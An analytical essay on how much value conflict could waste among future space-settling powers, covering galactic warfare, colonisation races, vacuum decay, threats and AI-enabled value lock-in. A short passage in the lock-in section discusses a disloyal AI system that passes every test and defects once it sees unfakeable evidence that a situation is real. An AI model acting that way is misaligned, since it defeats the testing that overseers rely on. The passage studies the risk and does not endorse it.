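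Long coexistence between powers is some reason to expect d to be low among them. Hirshleifer found that unregulated rivalry lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough to live on. Otherwise it can break down, for example into a hierarchy. So if arms were very decisive, one power would probably have conquered the rest already, and its values would govern everything.

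### When holding is cheaper than taking

The resources that go into arms also depend on whether space is defence-dominant. *Economics of Conflict* represents a defender's advantage by giving the defender's arms extra weight. If a defender would beat an equally armed attacker nine times in ten, the attacker needs nine times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning when d is 1, and 81 times when d is 0.5.

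*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extends Fearon's later model to work out how two states fare as attacking gets easier. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to deter. As that advantage shrinks, they need more arms to keep the peace, and eventually war breaks out. They do worst in the middle range, where they carry heavy arms burdens and wars are long and destructive. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short, and the winner no longer needs to arm against its rival. The first emperor of China, for example, conquered the rival states in nine years, after more than two centuries of fighting among them.

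Bressler and colleagues don't recommend conquest. Uniting by agreement brings the same savings without a war, and leaders have often underestimated how hard an attack would be, as Germany's did when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The paper's model has only two states, so it leaves out alliances. The result suggests that a small defensive advantage might not be enough to keep waste from conflict low among settled powers in space.

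### War between two galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the analysis in a 2026 video. In Millidge's scenario, each galaxy has a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent. Known physics applies, so nothing travels faster than light.

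Laser beams would arrive without warning. Wiblin puts the combined power of a galaxy's lasers at 10^35 watts and the energy needed to blow Earth apart at 10^32 joules. On those figures, the beam would destroy Earth in about a millisecond (he says a few microseconds, which is too short). But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit a star, because stars move predictably, but could miss a habitat that changes course. If the habitat altered its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it would be about 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance from its predicted position.

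Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light could look for their targets on arrival and steer towards them. Light from the launch would reach defenders first, giving them up to about 280,000 years of warning if the projectiles travel at 90% of the speed of light, or 25,000 years at 99%. Defenders could stop a projectile without destroying it, because burning its surface with a laser can blind it and push it slightly off course. It would then probably hit nothing.

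Invasion fleets would have to slow down. If they used rockets, they would have to carry their braking fuel the whole way, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years before they arrived. They would then face an opponent with a galaxy's industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually spend more than it could hope to win. Even a civilisation that only wanted raw materials would do better to gather them in its own galaxy. The main exceptions are an attacker that hates its target enough to accept the loss, and a young civilisation that hasn't yet prepared its defences.

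To prepare for war, Millidge's ideal defender would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits. It would hide spare factories, treat anything in a fixed place as expendable, and watch the whole galaxy and the space around it for incoming objects. Spreading a large mind's parts far apart would also slow its thinking, because signals would take longer to travel between them. A signal crosses a computer 10 kilometres wide in about 30 microseconds, but takes more than eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth.

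Wiblin says the sensor networks are within a settled power's means, but neither he nor Millidge estimates the resources all the precautions would take, which could easily exceed those needed for the weapons. By Ord's figures, dropping matter into black holes might release 5.7% of its mass as energy, while fusing hydrogen releases only about 0.7%. Large black holes can't be moved out of the way of an attack, so a power that feared one might avoid them and depend on fusion, which would give it about an eighth as much energy. Millidge suggests instead that power stations around the black hole could beam energy to mobile habitats, with the power accepting that it would lose the stations in a war. It might then give up little in peacetime.

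Wiblin infers that few of the universe's resources would go to waste in the long run, because mature civilisations are hard to dislodge. I think this moves too quickly from easy defence to low waste. The civilisations are hard to dislodge because they have scattered themselves across their galaxies, and the resources they use to do so are part of conflict waste. Unification wouldn't save all of these resources, because a unified order that feared aliens would need many of the same precautions, and even a peaceful civilisation might want the sensor networks for science and for spotting natural hazards.

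On Millidge's account, defence also has a much smaller advantage between neighbouring star systems. At a distance of four light years, an attacker's information would be eight years old when the beam arrived. The same change of one metre per second would have moved a habitat only about 250,000 kilometres, less than the distance from Earth to the Moon. To be sure of hitting it, the attacker would have to cover an area about 400 billion times smaller than in a war with Andromeda. If rival powers divided each galaxy star by star, most of their borders would lie between neighbouring systems, and they might fall in the middle range that Bressler and colleagues found to be the worst.

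### How far a laser can focus

Millidge's lasers wouldn't focus as tightly as he supposes. Light spreads out as it travels, however good the mirror, and the spot it makes has a radius of about

R = 1.22 λL / A

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and A is the width of the aperture. Millidge imagines apertures thousands of kilometres across that concentrate their light on a region with a radius of a few hundred kilometres. At a distance of 2.5 million light years and a wavelength of one micrometre, an aperture 3,000 kilometres wide makes a spot with a radius of nearly 10 million kilometres. Shrinking that to 200 kilometres would take an aperture about 140 million kilometres wide, which is close to the distance from Earth to the Sun. Hitting a planet-sized target, as in Wiblin's version, would take one about 4.5 million kilometres wide.

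*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge, makes the same objection but overstates it. It puts the required aperture at 10^14 to 10^15 metres, which by its own formula would produce a spot less than 300 metres in radius.

Planets and other fixed targets would still be in danger. A swarm of lasers around a single star could be as wide as Earth's orbit. The lasers would have to fill much of that width, because a sparse array sends most of its light outside the central spot. Even without better focusing, 10^35 watts spread over the larger spot would destroy Earth within an hour or two. But the attack would be very wasteful, because less than a millionth of the light would hit the planet.

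The correction strengthens Millidge's conclusion for wars between galaxies, as the critique also says. Between neighbouring stars, however, the spreading of the beam gives almost no protection, because at four light years the 3,000-kilometre aperture would make a spot only about 15 kilometres in radius.

### Other objections

The critique also says that deflecting projectiles would take a lot of energy. It estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside at 25 metres per second, enough to make it miss by 100 kilometres, would take about 10^20 joules. But launching the same projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much. The critique assumes that the defender has 4,000 seconds to act after the projectile comes within a light-hour. A defender waiting at the target would have only about 400, because light from the projectile would take an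 hour to arrive. The shorter warning makes outlying sensors and lasers important, but it doesn't come close to cancelling the defender's millionfold energy advantage.

Another objection is that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so they can't hide. The heat wouldn't help a laser operator who sees it millions of years late, but a projectile could use it to find targets as it arrives. Invasion fleets could brake without fuel by using magnetic sails, which drag against the thin gas between galaxies, but defenders could see the radiation from the sails.

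Two of Millidge's more exotic ideas look weaker. He suggests sheltering important equipment behind a black hole, but gravity bends light around the hole and can focus it on the far side. He also imagines lasers across a whole galaxy firing together, but they couldn't be coordinated quickly because signals would take tens of thousands of years to pass between them. They could still fire on a schedule set long in advance, which would be good enough for targets that don't move.

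The critique's most general complaint is that Millidge's result is circular because he assumes the two sides are equal. The assumption doesn't make the result circular, since a contest between equals could have favoured the attacker. But it does limit the result to equals or near-equals. Settled powers could differ greatly in size, and one with vastly more energy might overwhelm a well-prepared neighbour by sheer numbers.

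The assumption of known physics is harder to assess. If wormholes were possible, an invader could send one end of a wormhole to the enemy's galaxy and move its forces in from the other, which would solve its supply problem. Defenders could move their own forces the same way, so the discovery might help either side. A way of braking that was harder to detect would more clearly help attackers. If physics allowed a weapon that could destroy whole regions of space, powers could suffer enormous losses even though nobody could profit from conquest.

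## When conflict losses would not be modest

The low estimates for settled powers are based on the assumptions that territory already has owners, everybody would rather use resources than burn them, and no attack destroys much more than its target. Any of these assumptions might be false, and conflict could then waste far more than a few per cent of the future's value. If powers threaten to create things that their rivals find abhorrent, the harm could exceed the value of all the resources they are fighting over.

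### A race for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how colonists would behave if whoever reached a star first could keep it. They land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there for a while, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Let N be the number of seeds that an oasis can pay for, and A the number that colonists must launch for one to survive the journey. As long as the destinations are still empty, each settled oasis leads on average to

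G = N / A

new ones. Staying longer raises N, because the colony has more to spend. Flying further raises A, because more seeds break down or hit dust on the way.

Suppose G is 2 at the very front of the wave. Some colonists could then leave their oases a little earlier, or fly a little further between stops, and still have more than one successor each. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until G fell to 1 and the front consisted of colonists who travel at the highest average speed at which they can still replace themselves. If an oasis at that front has the resources to launch a million seeds, on average only one survives to settle somewhere.

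Colonists who used some of their resources for purposes other than expansion would fall out of the lead. If they used a tenth of each oasis to live well, they would have an average of 0.9 successors each instead of one. About 35% of their line would be left at the front after 10 generations, and about one in 38,000 after 100. They could recover their numbers by slowing down, but then others would reach the next stars first.

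The leaders use most of their resources on seeds that never arrive or on making seeds tougher. Hanson calculates that if seeds die at a constant rate per light year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more at the front than a million seeds that are half as likely to fail over each short stretch. Colonists would therefore devote up to a million times as many resources to each of the tougher seeds.

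The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony is free to act on its own values, that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, and that the wave runs for many generations before it meets another one. In a later paper, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed on who could settle what before the first ships left, this kind of selection might never start.

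Even when all the assumptions hold, the wave doesn't use up all the resources. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting all of a star's light, or extracting its mass, may take too long to interest colonists in a hurry. But the people who fall behind might not make good use of what is left, because if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will rush after the front instead of building anything that lasts. A later, slower wave with different values could do better, though Hanson acknowledges that the model gives little information about such waves. One that travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach only about half the volume that the first wave does.

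Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) gives reasons to expect much less waste. Hanson's colonists make many hops, which gives selection time to work. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had already outlined how a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, where new probes would settle the stars. That takes only two generations, so a line that held back a tenth of its resources would keep 81% of its numbers.

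Light also sets a speed limit, so extra fuel soon buys very little. A civilisation that makes probes from a fraction f of its available mass, and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, can give them a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. If half the mass goes on fuel, the probes travel at 87% of the speed of light. If 90% does, they reach 99.5%, and with 99% they reach 99.995%. Going from 90% to 99% means 11 times as much fuel for each kilogram of probe, in return for half a percentage point of speed. Dust and radiation would probably stop ships from going that fast anyway.

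Sandberg's formula implies that the mass of one solar system is enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10^22 stars at 96% of the speed of light. (Sandberg gives a tenth of this figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Losing one solar system out of 10^22 would be negligible.

A race could still become expensive once everybody had reached top speed, because then the winner would be a matter of luck. Each side could improve its odds by launching more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets. Suppose that two equal rivals want a prize worth V, and that each one's chance of winning is its share of all the spending. If they spend x₁ and x₂, the first expects to gain

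V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

If two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, each does best to spend V/4 when the other does the same. Together they waste half the prize's value. Ten equal rivals would waste 90% of it.

At the start of settlement, though, the rivals would not have enough resources to do this. They would own perhaps one solar system between them while competing for billions of galaxies, so they could use up everything they had and still waste almost none of the total. The losses become serious only if they stop along the way, harvest whole galaxies, and use those resources in the next round of competition. Sandberg finds that stopping can get a group to its target sooner. In one example, a group whose ships travel at only 55% of the speed of light gathers resources near home, then uses them for a fast dash to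 a target 200 light years away. It arrives after 214 years, ahead of a rival that flew straight there at 83% of the speed of light and took 240. If rivals did this repeatedly, with a new lottery each time, the result would resemble Hanson's model.

Conflict could waste more by making powers use their resources too early than by consuming fuel. Computation will take less energy as the universe cools, and Sandberg warns that using resources too early could yield 10^30 times less computation than waiting. If powers distrusted one another so much that they used everything at once rather than risk losing it, conflict waste would be close to 100% even without any fighting, at least on views that measure value by how much computation a civilisation can do.

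Powers with secure territory could safely wait. Sandberg assumes their territory would be secure because an owner can threaten to destroy its resources before an invader takes them, so the invader would gain nothing by attacking. But this threat wouldn't deter an invader who was happy to see the resources destroyed.

### Competitors that want growth for its own sake

When rivals spend resources only to keep up with each other, as in an arms race, they would all gain from slowing down, and they can agree to do so if each can trust the others to comply. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates such races from a harder problem. He is optimistic about avoiding many of the losses these races cause, but some competitors might not want to avoid them.

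Carlsmith calls these competitors "locust-like". They want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy just to travel 1% faster to the next. Nobody could persuade them to accept a slower race, because they want to burn things for its own sake. They might also like building weapons, in which case arms control would fail for the same reason.

Whether locusts would win depends on whether agents with good values can avoid a built-in disadvantage by copying whatever their rivals do, which is roughly what Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) assumes. Suppose a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, and they can gather, defend and bargain over them in the same ways. They differ only at the end, when one makes happy lives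 and the other makes paperclips, so they should do about equally well.

Copying works less well against locusts. A utilitarian would burn one galaxy if the extra speed won two others, but not if it won only half of another. A locust would burn the galaxy in both cases, so it gains a little from every trade the utilitarian has to refuse. These trades would probably be most common late in the race, when few unclaimed galaxies are left.

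How much the locusts gain from burning galaxies depends on the physics of travel. Over a billion light years, a ship that is 1% faster arrives about ten million years earlier. But no ship can be 1% faster than one that already travels at 99.5% of the speed of light. If everyone can travel that fast, locusts have much less to gain.

Good values could also be a handicap in more familiar ways. Carlsmith's examples include a power that refuses to lie or steal, one that won't use a strategy involving suffering or tyranny, and one that has to protect fragile biological humans. A power might also devote many resources to keeping its successors' values from drifting while its rivals don't. Reckless powers could beat careful ones, and a reply to the talk adds that a race to launch probes would put anyone who wanted to reflect first at a disadvantage. Unlike locusts, many of these rivals would still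 have reasons to accept a truce.

Locusts could arise without anyone deliberately creating them. Carlsmith describes a gradual pressure toward them, because agents who come to value power or growth for its own sake may compete better than those who want it for something else.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two scenarios that such pressure could lead to. In the first, people upload their minds to computers and find they can save effort by hiring specialised modules to do arithmetic, choose words or make decisions. Those who outsource more are more productive, and in the end nothing conscious remains, though the society might be extremely rich and complicated. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, art and games disappear because nonstop drudgery is more efficient.

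People who keep up the activities that make life worthwhile might lose everything to more efficient competitors. Or they might keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks. Bostrom regards this as a disaster too, because others would consume resources that could have supported good lives. The share can shrink quickly. If two economies start equal, and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the slower one has less than 1% of the total after 500 years.

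Bostrom doesn't think a single country could solve this by protecting its own way of life. If it taxed efficient but empty activities and subsidised valuable ones, it would become less productive, and rivals without such policies would overtake it. Selection would then act on states instead of individuals. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep the policy indefinitely. Bostrom adds that a long war for resources might end with a similar result, a permanent alliance able to enforce its laws on everyone, and that creating a singleton directly would avoid most of the losses along the way.

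This argument is strongest while economies can keep growing exponentially. A power spreading through space can't do that for long, because even at the speed of light its territory grows only with the cube of time. Once all the galaxies have owners and nobody can take them by force, a more productive neighbour can expand only by buying territory. The inhabitants' values could still drift, but a power that was content with what it had could enjoy it without being ruined by competitors.

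A world run by locusts might also be worth something. They would need spaceships and great intelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it's an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind would be conscious. Competition might produce a changing variety of creatures rather than endless copies of one. Carlsmith compares the result to nature today, about which people have mixed feelings. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

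### What a 20% estimate assumes

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk argued that competition with locusts probably wouldn't burn many of the galaxies' resources. The commenter thinks space is about 80% likely to be defence-dominant, and so estimates that not restraining locusts at all would lose roughly 20% of expected value. In the talk, Carlsmith had said he was surprised by how confident people are that defence has the advantage in space.

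To get from 80% to 20%, one has to assume that locusts do no damage at all if defence is easy, and destroy everything if it isn't:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

It also takes for granted that locusts will appear. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer a great deal.

| Chance that locusts appear | Loss if defence is easy | Loss if defence is hard | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
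| 100% | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 24% |
| 100% | One third | 100% | 47% |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 2% |

The zero in the second column is the least convincing of these assumptions. Easy defence protects whoever arrives first, which might be a locust. If locusts claimed a third of the galaxies before anyone else got there, nobody could take those galaxies back, and the expected loss would be nearly half. (In the expected-value formula, galaxies that locusts hold lower m, and those they burn while fighting raise w. The total matters here because a unified order that kept locusts from arising would save both.) Even peaceful neighbours would have to spend resources on defences, as Millidge's scattered habitats illustrate.

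Even if locusts appear and defence is hard, the loss might not be total. The other powers might together be much stronger than the locusts, or might stop them early. Defence may also be easy between galaxies but hard between neighbouring stars, in which case no single probability that defence is hard applies to both.

Taken at face value, 20% is already a large loss. On the simplest assumptions of the break-even calculation, avoiding it would justify accepting up to a one in five chance of flawed lock-in, provided that unification prevented the locusts. The commenter also agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence proved hard, or while people were unsure, as they are now.

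### One weapon that could destroy everything

Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It is unclear whether any civilisation could set off this "vacuum decay". If one could, somebody with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere, as another reply to Carlsmith's talk points out.

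Strong defences would not help against a weapon that triggers vacuum decay. The bubble of decay would arrive almost as soon as the light that could warn of it, and neither armour nor distance would stop it. An attacker would gain no territory by using the weapon, but an accident, a fanatic or a failed bluff could still set it off.

Suppose that each of n independent powers has a chance ε of ever setting off the weapon. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one doesn't is

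1 − (1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, the danger grows like this:

| Number of independent powers | Chance that at least one uses the weapon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

A civilisation with billions of galaxies could plausibly contain a million powers. Even if each were safer than any government in history, together they would probably still destroy everything. But this assumes that the weapon is possible. If there is a one in ten chance that physics allows it, a million powers would have a 6.3% chance of destroying everything, and the chance could not exceed 10% however many powers there were.

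The powers might not be independent either. If they all ran on the same well-tested machines, their risks would overlap, and each additional power would add less danger. In the extreme case where either all of them use the weapon or none does, a million powers are no more dangerous than one.

A recurring risk would cause much larger losses. If one power has a one in a billion chance per century of setting off the weapon, it can expect to last about 100 billion years. A million such powers would have a combined chance of one in 1,000 per century and could expect to last about 100,000 years, which is too short for light from Earth to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Unless the risk per power kept falling, a multipolar order would lose almost all of its future.

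The risk depends on how many people or machines could build the weapon, whether or not they belong to separate states. A world government with a billion citizens who could each build one would be no safer than a billion small countries, unless it stopped them. Unification lowers the risk only if it prevents construction everywhere, including in places that take millions of years to reach.

Cosmic expansion eventually limits the damage. A bubble that started on Earth today would in time reach the whole affectable universe, but one that started after the groups of galaxies had separated could destroy only its own group. The civilisation as a whole would then be much harder to destroy, so the most dangerous period is before the separation.

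### Threats that cost more than the resources spent

A threat can do more harm than war, which destroys at most what people have, because carrying out a threat can involve making something its victim considers terrible. Suppose, as Forethought does, that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he hands them over, the resources go to uses he thinks worthless. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice, whereas in an ordinary moral trade both sides think they have improved things.

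To see how large the losses can be, let e be the share of resources that powers use to carry out threats, and let each unit used this way do k times as much harm as the best use of a unit would do good. If everyone puts the rest to perfect use, the value of the future is

(1 − e) − ke = 1 − (1 + k)e

With e at 1% and k at 1, the future loses 2% of its value. If k is 10 it loses 11%, and if k is 99 it loses all of it. At still higher values of k the future is worse than nothing, even though 99% of resources go to the best possible purpose. A measure of waste that counted only lost resources would be 1% in every case.

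Powers that understood each other perfectly would seldom need to carry out threats, for the same reason they would seldom fight. But they could misjudge one another's resolve, or carry out one threat to make the next more believable. Some might refuse on principle ever to give in to a threat. That policy discourages threats in general, but it leads to disaster if the other side has already committed to carrying one out. Nobody has a good estimate of e. Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats deeply and that very little public writing about them exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

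The damage also depends on which moral view is correct. Small numbers of executed threats do only modest damage on a linear view that weighs good and bad equally. But the same threats could cancel most of the future's value if bad things weigh much more than good things, or take far fewer resources to produce.

Views on which value has a ceiling can be either the least or the most exposed to conflict losses, depending on when the ceiling applies. Suppose a civilisation creates a million units of good and 200 units of bad, and the ceiling is 100. If the view subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling, the future still scores 100. If it applies the ceiling to the good alone and counts the bad separately, without limit, the good scores 100, the bad scores −200, and the future is worth −100.

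Forethought thinks a mostly great future is likely despite some executed threats if value has an upper limit, goods and bads offset each other before that limit applies, and bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. If goods and bads count separately, a mostly great future is unlikely. If both have limits, and the limit on bads is at least as large, a big civilisation will probably reach both and end up with a total value of zero or below. If only goods have a limit, the future is probably worse than nothing. People who think goods and bads count separately should care far more about threats than about wars.

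Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent these threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. A unified order with many factions could therefore have the same problem. It would need rules that stopped its members from extorting one another, and having a single highest authority doesn't guarantee such rules.

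### How much restraint each danger calls for

Preventing a settlement race requires only an agreement among those able to launch, because all of them lose by racing. They would have to agree early because, as Sandberg points out, nobody can enforce coordination once settlers are very far apart. They could remain independent in everything else.

Locusts would never keep such an agreement, so others have to prevent them from arising or becoming strong. An audience member suggested that everyone else could coordinate to allow any values except the locusts', and Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values caused the problem. An alliance of independent powers could enforce such a ban while locusts were still small. It would have to act quickly if space is defence-dominant, because locusts that had already claimed a galaxy would be as hard to remove as anyone else.

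Preventing competition from eroding everything of value is a bigger task, and it requires a singleton if Bostrom is right that selection moves up to whichever level nobody controls. The singleton could still be minimal, taxing or restricting only what threatened others. It could leave room for experiments because it would keep the power to intervene later.

Universal weapons make the best case for a unified order, because a few holdouts can be dangerous even if everyone else shows restraint. In the example of a million powers, each with a one-time, one-in-a-million risk of destroying everything, a treaty that made 99% of them perfectly safe would cut the total risk from 63% to 1%. But if the same risk recurred every century, one of the remaining 10,000 powers could be expected to destroy everything within about 10,000 years. Only an authority that reached everyone could prevent this. It would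 have to be able to overrule any power that tried to build the weapon, but it wouldn't need to take a position on anything else.

Partial restraint helps more against threats than against universal weapons, at least on views where the harm grows in proportion to the number of threats carried out. If nine in ten powers gave up extortion, much of the loss would disappear even if the rest continued. But on some views, a tiny amount of something terrible can outweigh all the good in a civilisation. A few holdouts would then be nearly as dangerous as they are with universal weapons, so a ban would have to cover almost everyone.

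## How a unified order could fix its values for good

The break-even formula shows how much risk of flawed lock-in is worth running, but not how large the risk is. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that a government could keep its values fixed for a billion years, though none has yet done so for even a few thousand. The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

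### A narrower range of values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" to mean that the range of values open to powerful actors becomes much narrower and is very unlikely to widen again. Lock-in doesn't have to be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

Under this definition, regimes can keep changing after a lock-in event. If ten ideologies each have a real chance of shaping the future and a war eliminates eight of them, the war is a lock-in event, even though the remaining two might alternate in power forever and rewrite the laws each time. A broader definition covers any important feature of the future. Under it, human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of many independent waves of settlers if it makes coordination between them permanently impossible.

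Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change, without making clear who would be unable to change them. A definition based on probabilities avoids that problem. However, as Forethought acknowledges, it treats a dictator's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for thousands of years and would still listen to a new argument.

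### Building an institution that doesn't change

An institution with fixed values would first need a record of them detailed enough to settle new questions. Writing is poor at this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A future institution could instead store whole minds, such as emulations of its founders' brains or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. The values could be almost anything, such as reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that voters must make all the major decisions.

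The institution would then need AI systems that reliably pursue those values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Forethought thinks a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of this problem. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid everyone else from running anything better. The AI might also not need to understand the values perfectly. For example, a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop all the flagrant ones.

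Storing the values is the easy part. Suppose that each bit of a stored mind has a 1% chance per year of flipping by accident. If the institution keeps three copies and restores every bit to the majority value once a year, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Keeping three copies reduces each bit's yearly risk of an uncorrected error from 1% to 0.03%, and each further pair of copies reduces it by another large factor. With 41 copies, a mind of 10^15 bits would have about a one in 4,500 chance of any uncorrected error in a trillion years. This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor can destroy every bit in a building at once, so the copies would have to be far apart.

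But error correction protects only against accidents. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values even if every computation is correct. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original system whenever it faced an important decision, and give it only the information it needed. Several restarted copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

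The same systems could supervise their more experienced successors, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. Tests alone wouldn't be enough, because a disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw evidence the testers couldn't fake that the situation was real, such as the factors of an enormous number. Forethought suggests watching systems especially closely whenever they receive such an input.

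Majority votes among copies would remove random drift, but they wouldn't help if a new argument persuaded every copy. An institution that was afraid enough of this could avoid the argument or forbid philosophy altogether. At the extreme, it could also stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up. Institutions willing to go this far would find it easiest to keep their values, which is worrying because they would also be the least likely to discover a mistake.

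Rebellion is the remaining internal threat. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If loyal machines did all the essential work, a general strike or a mutiny would achieve nothing. The institution could also assign an AI system to watch each person all the time. Forethought notes that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. For eight billion people, that would come to about $700 trillion a year, or six times what the world now produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of today's world output. That would still be a substantial policing cost (c in the formula), but it would be a very small share of a much richer society's output.

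The institution might not need universal surveillance, because it mainly has to stop anyone from leaving for unclaimed parts of space or building weapons that could threaten it. MacAskill adds that rulers who could design their subjects might not need to watch them at all, because the subjects would sincerely approve of the regime.

### Millions of years, or trillions

Forethought concludes that such an institution could last for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. The estimated risk that one destroys human civilisation is about one in 10,000 per century. If that were the only risk, the expected lifetime would be a million years. Machines would be much safer than humans, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano blocked sunlight. In one or two billion years the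 Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, but the institution could have moved by then.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storing information and resisting attack as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would adopt the intended values and keep them, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last a few million years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. A trillion years requires space travel and at least some new technology. Leaving aside aliens, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for that long, and they put the overall chance at 20% or more.

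Aliens are the most likely source of disruption, because they might already be stronger than our civilisation when the two meet. That meeting is probably billions of years away. The institution would also end when it ran out of usable energy, or if a physical catastrophe struck the whole universe. A more immediate danger is a computer attack that spreads everywhere because power is centralised.

These claims concern what would be possible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, or if it had somehow become dominant. They don't show that anyone would want to set one up, and Forethought acknowledges that almost nobody may choose to create an institution whose goals they could never revise.

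### What unification adds

Most of these mechanisms would work just as well in one country among many. Unification matters because it removes two of the pressures that have changed or destroyed regimes in the past.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Spain and its allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | Unification, or very strong defences |
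| Foreign example | Soviet officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier | Unification |
| Death of leaders | China began to move toward a market economy after Mao died | Rulers or machines that don't die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Having nothing important left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or allow one to happen | Loyal machines |

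The economist Bryan Caplan examined the first three in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter he excerpted on Econlib (2005). Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent or a lucky accident. He thinks their main difficulty is succession. To last, a regime must train reliable successors. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let them learn about the outside world, where they see that other people live better, and they lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, and its future leaders would have no outside world to compare it with. Caplan therefore considers movement toward world government the great political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem the great technological one.

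The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a similar argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, and adds in an essay for the Cato Institute that people harmed by a world government could not move elsewhere. Emigration protects individuals and puts pressure on governments that want to keep their workers.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which quotes these figures, roughly estimates the risk over the next century at about 0.3%. It gets this by multiplying a 25% chance that permanent rule becomes technically possible, a 25% chance that somebody attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

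In Caplan's numbers, lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely with unification, but unification doesn't cause all of that difference. A totalitarian state could itself unify the world by conquering every other country, and his 25% includes those cases. Caplan gives no figure for a federation that democracies had joined by agreement, but it would presumably be lower. Somin, a critic of world government, puts the chance that such a government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far less than 50%.

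Some evidence also suggests that succession matters less than Caplan believes. In an analysis that Forethought cites, Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power in other ways first. The leaders' deaths may still have mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union and China, where the party kept power but changed its policies.

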